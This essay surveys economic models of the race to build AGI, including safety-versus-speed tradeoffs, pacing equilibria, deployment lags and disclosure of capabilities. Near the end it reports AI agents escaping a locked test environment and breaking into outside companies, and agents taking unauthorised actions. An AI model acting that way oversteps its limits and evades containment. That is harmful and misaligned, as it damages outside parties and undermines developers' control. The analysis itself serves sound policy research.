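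The model's most alarming figures, however, come from assuming an enmity of 1, which is extreme because it means that developers consider losing to a rival as bad as disaster. In the earlier example of superintelligence, winning was worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. Losing was therefore 20 points worse than winning and disaster 100 points worse, which gives an enmity of 0.2. With μ at 1.5 and no information, as many as seven developers would then take full precautions, though two developers that know each other's capabilities would still run a 13 per cent risk of disaster.

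The model also lets any developer remove all danger by choosing s = 1, but nobody knows how to do this with a very powerful system. Each developer chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh call it a static race, which leaves out what rivals can observe and how they respond to one another over time.

### A budget divided between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model developers who each divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. They find that if more developers share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

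The logic resembles that of the older model. A developer's own carelessness matters only if that developer wins, which happens less often when there are more competitors. Extra speed raises a developer's chance of winning by lowering its rivals' chances, and a developer with a one-in-five chance has more to gain this way than one with a one-in-two chance.

A small example illustrates this, though its numbers and formulas are not the paper's. Several developers split a fixed pool of resources into equal budgets. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. The winner's risk of causing a disaster is the square root of the fraction of its budget spent on speed, so spending 4 per cent gives a 20 per cent risk and spending 9 per cent gives a 30 per cent risk. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every developer loses 200 if there is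 a disaster.

Suppose all n developers run a risk of q, and one of them spends 1 per cent more on speed. Its chance of winning grows by (1 − 1/n) per cent, and winning instead of a rival is worth 100(1 − q). Its risk grows by half a per cent, and turning a safe win into a disaster costs it 300. These balance when

(1 − 1/n)(1 − q) × 100 = ½ × q × 300.

| Developers | Budget spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Value of AGI to the winner |
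|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 9% | 31% | 8 |
| 4 | 11% | 33% | 0 |
| 5 | 12% | 35% | −4 |
| 8 | 14% | 37% | −11 |

The last column is 100(1 − q) − 200q, and it turns negative when there are more than four developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of developers in their model. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a developer below that number and a negative one above it, where developers still race. In the example, the expected value changes sign at a risk of one third, which is also the threshold W/(W + |D|) for a developer deciding whether to build alone, but here competition pushes the risk past that threshold.

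In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained why developers keep racing. She said a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it had dropped out, so it has little to lose by competing and might win. In the example, one of five developers expects a payoff of −57 if it stays in the race and −67 if it leaves, because the other four still build, with a 33 per cent risk of catastrophe. It would get 0 if nobody built. Developers may want a general halt well before their number reaches the critical number, since even with only two, each expects −12.5 before it knows who will win.

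*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating investment in AGI as an option that a firm can use now or later. It calls the result a "suicide region", where competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper presents this as overturning the idea that players hold back when the shared catastrophe is large enough. That idea can still be right in a stag hunt if each developer expects the others to stop.

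Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in expectation, but when there are fewer developers than the critical number, extra resources can also lower the risk by letting each developer spend more on both safety and speed. This complicates proposals to tax or ration computing power.

### The prize and the shared hazard

Competition gives a developer two reasons to go too fast. One is the contest, in which going faster raises its chance of winning the prize and lowers its rivals' chances. The other is the shared hazard, a risk of disaster that any one developer can raise for all of them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each contributes.

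The model follows three developers through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to research that makes its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months.

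Gan asks how much an additional month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts the delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small.

- Under a common rule all three developers delay together. One of them still gets the prize, so the only loss is the cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month. They accept the month if it cuts the hazard by at least that much.
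- A developer that delays alone also loses 0.25 per cent by waiting, plus another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning get worse. A catastrophe would destroy all three developers' stakes, and its own stake is a third of the total, so it counts only a third of the benefit. It therefore demands a cut three times as large as its loss of 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

With N developers, the second figure is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly cost of waiting, π is the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds. Gan uses 0.5 for π and 0.075 for κ. With these values, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, instead of the one-in-three chance it would have without a lead.

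Three racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the risk is still 47 per cent.

Capability research comes close to a halt during the 69-month takeoff, getting only 0.06 per cent of computing power. The takeoff ends only because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, which means it grows nearly 3,000-fold over the period. Investors might not pay for that growth while capability barely improved, and the takeoff would then last even longer. The rule also maximises only the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out consumers' benefits and everyone else's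 losses from a catastrophe.

The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the gap between 75 and 6 per cent risk if it is removed first, but only 39 per cent if it is removed second. If the prize stopped rewarding speed, the risk would fall to 12 per cent, even though developers would still ignore two thirds of the hazard. If each developer instead began by counting the whole hazard of its own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards would lower it to 6 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the weight a developer gives every private gain from speed relative to the hazard, and the prize is the largest of those gains.

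Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent risk at full speed.

| Share of the gap due to the contest | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

All these figures rest on illustrative judgments. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest, κ, without observing it, so that racing developers would put exactly half their computing power into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that half the other forces do not explain. The 91 per cent follows from these assumptions and is not a measurement of the industry.

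The calibration fails for some plausible inputs, because no value of κ makes racing developers settle on half. This happens if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, or if a year's pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49 per cent (Gan assumes 40). These limits are close to what forecasters expect. The AI Futures Project's model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the length of the takeoff, and surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although those are not risks from a takeoff at full speed.

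At such low risks, developers go past half even without the contest, because they lose by waiting and ignore others' losses. A short takeoff fails instead because it packs the same danger into fewer months, so a month of delay adds more exposure and is worth less. With κ left at 0.075 and a nine-month takeoff, developers race as fast as the model allows and run a 77 per cent risk. Delay helps only because safety researchers learn during it. If they learned nothing, even developers under a common rule would not slow down.

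When developers are required to do more safety research, they respond to the lower danger by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If every developer must raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

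Restraint by one developer does little more. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the total risk is 57 per cent. Risk falls by about a quarter as much as it would if the rule bound all three.

An ideal form of open source would remove both forces. If every developer published each finding about capabilities immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Because all developers would work from the same frontier, each one's research would change the timing and the hazard for everyone in the same proportion. Each developer would then weigh the whole hazard against the losses from waiting, as in setting a common rule, and the takeoff would again last 69 months. In practice, developers release findings late and keep some research private, and each of these practices restores a reason to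 hurry. Foreign rivals can also read what developers publish. Gan's model defines catastrophe as developers losing control, so it leaves out deliberate harm done with published methods.

### The effect of one more developer

In all three models, an extra developer usually makes the race more dangerous, but the models add developers in different ways. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more developers, while Gan gives each new developer its own computing power. In Gan's model, going from two developers to three raises the risk from 53 to 75 per cent. With four or five, each developer puts the maximum share of its computing power, 95 per cent, into research, and the risk is 81 per cent.

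Those percentages assume that a given share of computing power used for research creates the same total hazard regardless of the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, competition puts less pressure on each of them beyond three developers, because the prize is a smaller part of what the industry stands to gain, and each may do less research. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, with up to five developers, but there is no general proof.

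Merging two developers ends the rivalry between them and keeps their combined resources, which could support more safety work. Closing one of them instead removes its computing power and any danger it would have created.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception, in which adding developers lowers the risk, when developers know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two developers and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak developers cut corners in this case, and the more developers there are, the less likely the winner is to be weak.

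In an earlier paper, Bueno de Mesquita's co-author Polborn (2025) found a more general result in the opposite direction. In that model, danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and whether a given level can last depends only on the most reckless player. Whether more developers mean more danger therefore depends on how the race is modeled, but there is broader support for the claim that two developers are more dangerous than one.

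The effect of a new developer also depends on its goals. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private developers to be more careful. The models of Armstrong and Gan cannot show this effect because every developer in them has the same goals.

### The case for competition

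Economists usually expect competition to benefit customers, and customers often want safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because doing so is hard to separate from making a better product.

Suppose Armstrong and colleagues' model is changed so that customers' preference for reliable systems gives a developer back half a point of score for each point of safety. Cutting safety then improves its chance of winning by only half as much, and the equilibrium safety level doubles. With e = 1, μ = 1.5 and five developers who know nobody's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster falls from 70 to 40 per cent. If customers' preference gave back the whole point, safety would no longer lower a developer's score, and every developer would choose the maximum.

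Customers can reward only the safety measures they can see, and they have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore makes an exception for catastrophic risks, arguing that leading firms neglect the research needed to investigate and reduce them. Its evidence includes reports that firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, though these reports don't show whether a firm without rivals would have taken more time.

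Competition can also make firms too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. A first-mover advantage can lead competing firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments instead of paying for its own, and then too few firms enter. This applies to product releases, where firms can learn from a rival's mistakes. Waiting would teach them much less if the first serious mistake could be so catastrophic that no one could recover from it.

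Having fewer developers would also give those that remain more power. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, mentions critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita argues that developers above the critical number may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Established firms that wanted protection from newcomers would ask for many of the same rules, so it is not possible to tell firms' motives from their requests alone. Gan's model does not include prices or customer demand, so it cannot be used to assess how much a common rule would harm consumers. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output.

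The most complete form of consolidation would be a single project for the United States and its allies. The essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* predicts that this would reduce racing among Western developers, but finds the effect on the race with China unclear. The merged project might speed up or slow down, and China might speed up in response. The essay also points out that a merger would end any competition among Western developers to be safer, as well as the competition to be faster. If Gan's figures applied to one Western and one Chinese project, the risk would still be 53 per cent.

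## When rivals slow down without being forced to

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, developers choose only once. A developer that can change its speed during the race can slow down for a month, watch its rivals, and speed up again if they have not slowed down too, losing only a month's progress. Its rivals also know that it may respond if they speed up. These responses can make restraint profitable even for firms that care only about themselves.

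### A race against a moving threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-maximising firms will slow down together without a regulator. The model has four parts:

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a pause costs it no capability that it already has.
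- A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents how far safety research and society's preparations have come.
- There is no risk while the more capable of the two firms is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that stays the same or rises with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
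- A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Pacing here means moving at speed g, exactly level with the threshold. A firm already above the threshold has to pause until safety catches up, and the risk continues during the pause.

The paper's main example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate of r = 3. Profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1 if both firms race, and half as fast if both pace.

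As the firms race, they move further above the threshold, so the hazard may keep changing. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as under the true hazard. In the example it is 0.9.

If two level firms start at the threshold and race forever, each gets 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9, or about 0.345, for each unit of its initial profit. If they pace forever, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.4. Both firms therefore prefer that both pace rather than both race, but two cutoffs determine whether they will pace.

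The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace instead of racing. In the example it is 0.5. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. In the example it is 1. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows alone also loses ground to its rival.

- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing together is worth more than pacing together. Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not.
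- If it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold. The middle case is a stag hunt played over time.

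The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is quite different but also has a middle range of this kind. A player that always develops unsafely may lose everything, but its rival does not share the loss. If each player must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, both being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria when the risk of that loss is between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent. At 70 per cent, a player facing a safe rival gets a payoff of 59 by being safe and about 36 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it gets 5.4 by being safe and about 20 by being unsafe.

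### Why the leader won't slow down alone

Suppose the leader is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader faces no risk during that time but loses its lead. The table shows the leader's payoff per unit of its initial profit. The paper gives the first two payoffs for a hazard of 0.9, and the rest follow from its formulas.

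| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At 0.9, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. If it slowed down, the leader would gain a short period of safety but permanently lose its lead. If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the leader would get 0.3699 by slowing down.

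The leader loses only 1.5 per cent by slowing down if its rival keeps racing, and gains 7 per cent if the rival then paces. If the leader could tell which the rival was doing as soon as the rival caught up, it should therefore slow down when it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance of the rival pacing. At a hazard of 1.2 the leader should slow down whatever it expects the rival to do, and at 0.3 it should always race.

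In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no single company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. But a leader also refuses to slow down alone in the middle case, where both firms could keep to a joint slowdown.

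Anthropic has taken two positions that together fit the middle case. According to the newspaper Dawn, in February 2026 it withdrew a pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI, saying the pledge would no longer apply if rivals were close to matching its capabilities. Lawfare reports that in June it said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The second statement is weak evidence because it commits Anthropic to nothing until the other developers' actions can be verified.

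### The threat of racing

Firms can also sustain pacing with a grim trigger. In the repeated game this required patience, because a firm that cheated gained for a whole round before its rival could respond. Here each firm sees the other's speed at once and can match it, so cheating gives no head start and each firm only has to compare pacing together with racing together. The threat works in the example because pacing together yields 0.4 and racing together yields 0.345.

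The threat must also be credible. Fudenberg and Koh show that this condition holds when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. Patience still matters if the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, since a patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger later in the race. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the discount rate does not affect either cutoff.

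Firms that would pace if they started at the threshold may still race if they start too far above it. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold. Two firms that are level with each other will then pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they race forever, because during a pause they would still face the risk while their profits stopped growing. Firms that wait too long before trying to slow down may therefore lose the chance.

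Cooperation also doesn't always make the firms safe. If the discount rate plus the hazard is below α, the middle range has an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both profit more than they would from pacing. Two firms that trusted each other could therefore agree to take turns, which would be more dangerous for everyone else than pacing.

### Models hidden inside a company

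The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a new model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a deployment lag L. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and the rival can never close that lead.

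With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L).

The first term is what the firm would get if its rival never found out, and the rest is what it loses when the rival starts racing. Cheating is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3, and 0.4, the same as pacing, with a lag of 0.61. If the lag is any longer, cheating is worth more than pacing, and pacing breaks down.

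| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At a hazard of 1 or more, racing is so dangerous that a firm would not gain from it even if its rival never noticed. But when there is a lag, racing is still a Nash equilibrium at every level of hazard. If two firms are level and both are racing, the one that slows down gives up profit without making itself safer, because the other still determines the risk.

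These times have no calendar unit, and Fudenberg and Koh did not fit the example to the AI industry. For a firm that discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years, which would make the longest lag 18 years, but profits would then grow by only about 3 per cent a year when both firms race. The longest lag also depends heavily on how much a firm's lead takes from its rival. If α and β are both higher by 1, it falls from 0.61 to 0.19, even though racing together and pacing together are worth the same as before. The example therefore supports the claim that long lags undermine pacing, but a regulator could not use it to set a maximum lag.

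Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest having an evaluator work inside the company, such as METR, which assesses the dangers of AI systems. Such an arrangement would shorten the lag without requiring earlier release.

The assumption that hidden AI models create no risk no longer holds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. If secret models create risk before they earn money, racing in secret is less profitable than in the game-theoretic model, but it endangers everyone else sooner.

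### The fear of coming second

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. A firm considering an expensive, irreversible investment normally has a reason to wait, because it can invest later when it knows more. Economists call this the option value of waiting. In Tan's model, waiting also allows more safety research, which raises the chance π that AGI will be safe. But if a player waits, its rival may deploy first and take everything.

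Let V be the value of safe AGI to the player that deploys it, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss that each player suffers in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But leading has a positive expected value only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. The "suicide region" is the range of V between these two thresholds.

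If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 500, the suicide region runs from 12.5 to 137.5. If V is 100, the leader expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −100, so each player wants to be first. Doubling D to 1,000 raises the upper boundary to 262.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5. Tan concludes that a worse disaster only widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that both players wait. If neither deploys, each gets 0, or more if safety research makes a later deployment worthwhile. Assume that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. With V at 100 and D at 500, the payoffs are:

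| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −30 |
| A deploys | −30, −100 | −65, −65 |

This game is a stag hunt. A player does better by waiting if it is at least 54 per cent confident that its rival will wait too. The whole suicide region has this structure, because a player there loses by deploying alone but loses more by coming second. A worse disaster therefore also widens the range in which both players could safely wait if they trusted each other.

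Abraham and colleagues make a similar argument, and Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins. In a race already under way, Tan argues, a player should take its rival's acceleration as given. That is right if the rival is about to deploy whatever happens, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are also already developing and can still slow down. Tan's model differs from theirs mainly in decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead determines who wins. In Tan's model the first deployment ends the contest, so nobody can respond to it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's a lead raises the leader's profits but the rival can still race.

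Tan's model also does not calculate the option value of waiting. Its two thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves the best time to deploy for later work. The model explains why fear could make players move too early, but doesn't show that they must.

The fear is stronger for a player that thinks it is the safer one. Going first gives it an extra D × (π of its own system − π of its rival's), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium is 500 × 0.1 = 50. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. In that case, it would expect −110 from leading and −150 from following.

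The premium grows with D, so the players most afraid of disaster have the most reason to hurry. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. When V is 100, a player with these beliefs would still prefer that both wait, but it would need to be 67 per cent confident that its rival will wait, rather than 54 per cent.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Tan predicts that a limited disaster (often called a warning shot) would do little to slow the race, since it would mainly raise the players' estimates of D. The incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of this. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*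 (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its agents also took unauthorised actions.

Both companies paused without a regulator forcing them to, so incidents can lead developers to accept some delay. But the pauses were short and partial, and each followed failures of the company's own systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its pause only on 1 September, when most of the affected training had resumed, and a rival cannot respond to a pause it doesn't know about. The episode is therefore better evidence that companies respond to danger in their own laboratories than that they slow down in response to each other.

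An incident could still have a larger effect by changing what developers expect of their rivals. In a stag hunt, a company that sees its competitors frightened has more reason to believe they will hold back. After the breach, OpenAI's Sam Altman said pacing development was in everyone's interest. If rivals believed this, they could become more willing to wait, even though the disaster they feared was no worse than before.

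### Changing the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh assume two identical firms. If the firms differ, both will pace only if pacing is worth more than racing to each of them. Suppose one firm has α = 3 instead of 2, perhaps because it profits more easily from new capabilities, with everything else in the main example unchanged. It would get 0.526 if both raced and 0.5 if both paced, so it would race. Its more cautious rival would then have to decide how to respond.

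Having more firms creates a different problem, because one firm that keeps racing can undo everyone else's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is irreversible. It extends its argument for stopping to any number of firms, but the argument relies on each firm seeing the others stop.

In Gan's model, when one of N equal developers slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps without winning. This is always true with two developers, but the prize must be more than 3 times as large with three developers and more than 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down in response, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed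 over safety*.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard and agree on its size. If one firm in the main example put the effective hazard at 0.3 instead of 0.9, it would expect a payoff of 0.435 from racing together and 0.4 from pacing together, so it would race. Real estimates also differ widely. Gan cites a forecasting group that gives a 25 per cent chance of AI taking over by 2100, and a researcher who gives a 75 per cent chance of disaster during a rapid takeoff with almost no safety effort. These figures cover different periods and conditions, so they are not direct estimates of the hazard, but developers that disagreed this much could easily be in different regions of the model.

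The model also assumes that pacing is completely safe. If some risk remained at the threshold, the lower cutoff would rise by the same amount. In the example, where the effective hazard is 0.9, a remaining hazard of 0.3 would raise the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8, and pacing would still be worthwhile. A remaining hazard of 0.5 would raise the cutoff to 1, above the effective hazard, and both firms would prefer to race.

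The model takes the speed of safety progress, g, as given. Faster progress favours pacing, because firms that stay at the threshold can advance more quickly. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The developers in Gan's model, by contrast, have no safe speed, and they use part of any gain in safety to go faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the risk at their original speed would fall from 75 to 63 per cent, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent.

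In practice the developers do much of the safety research themselves. A pause in capability work could raise g by freeing people and computing power for that research. It could also lower g if researchers need more advanced models to study the dangers, or if the developer has less money to pay them. A developer might also leave safety research to its rival, since both benefit from a higher threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot show which of these effects is larger.

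Finally, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to other people. If a firm gave that harm the same weight as the loss of its own business, and the harm grew in proportion to the value of the business, the firm would act as if the hazard were twice as high. An effective hazard of 0.3, at which two such firms can only race, would count as 0.6, at which they could also pace.

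## What rivals can see of each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a long deployment lag lets a firm race in secret, and pacing breaks down. This is a reason for developers to show each other more, but the effect of disclosure in the models depends on whether a developer reveals its capability, the care it takes over safety, or its compliance with an agreement.

### Capability

Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is high, developers who know each other's capabilities run a slightly greater risk than developers who each know only their own. In their model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, relax that rule. Two states trade safety for speed as in the older model, but the one with the higher score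 is only more likely to win. Its chance is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, the state in front wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1, 92 per cent if m is 5 and 99 per cent if m is 10.

Suppose two states know they are equally capable, and enmity is 0.9. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. This gain balances the added risk, as in the older model, when each state's safety is 2/(0.9m), or 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10. The table gives the chance of disaster for other gaps in capability, calculated from the paper's payoffs.

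| Known gap in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

Rivals who know they are close are more inclined to cut safety, because a small cut could decide the race. Rivals who know they are far apart are less inclined to, though this applies mostly to the leader. With a gap of 1 and m at 5, the leader takes full precautions and wins 84 per cent of the time. The laggard sets its safety at only 0.34, lower than if the two were level, but it seldom wins.

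A state that knows only its own capability has to prepare for an average rival. Making both capabilities public therefore raises the risk in some races and lowers it in others, and whether the overall risk rises or falls depends on m. With μ, the highest possible capability, at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As m falls, close rivals raise their safety fastest, because cutting corners no longer decides which of them wins. When the highest score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49 per cent for these values, whether or not capabilities are public. Secrecy therefore reduces risk most in races that are quite decisive but still depend partly on luck.

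The result also assumes that the loser's carelessness is harmless. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, the laggard's low safety matters even when it loses, and each state takes fewer precautions because its rival's tests can undo the benefit. In the simplest case, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and the highest score always wins. With the same μ and enmity, the risk is then 20 per cent if only the winner's safety counts and 56 per cent if both states' safety counts equally. AI developers are closer to the situation where both count, since they all use powerful models internally before anyone has won.

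The paper illustrates its results with the missile and space races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the two countries were close, and it set off the space race. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they were chosen to fit the theory, and the missile race began with a false claim, which the model does not allow.

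The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Secrecy and spending grew as the amount needed became clearer. If AI follows the same course, publishing capabilities would be safer early in the race than late. However, nobody has measured whether AI's decisiveness is now above or below 6.

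### Safety practice and safety findings

The states in this model choose their safety levels at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's care. Suppose instead that one of two evenly matched states, with an enmity of 0.9 and m equal to 5, could prove before the other chooses that it will take full precautions. The other's best reply is to raise its safety from 0.44 to 0.81, because it can now stay ahead while taking less risk. The careful state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 28 per cent, but its expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.34 because the chance of disaster falls from 56 to 14 per cent. Showing care can therefore benefit a state even when showing capability would not, provided the rival can check the claim and the careful state cannot go back on it.

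Outsiders can check some of a developer's safety precautions without learning much about its capabilities. Gan points out that monitoring how much computing power a developer gives to safety research does not reveal its discoveries. The White House Accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. This makes their precautions more visible, but the accord sets no penalties, so promises to take precautions are not much harder to break.

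Information about a danger is harder to separate from information about capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. By doing so, Anthropic warned defenders but also let rivals know that such a model existed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a developer that has verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets others protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the developer has made progress. The rival may then speed up, even though it now knows that the danger is real.

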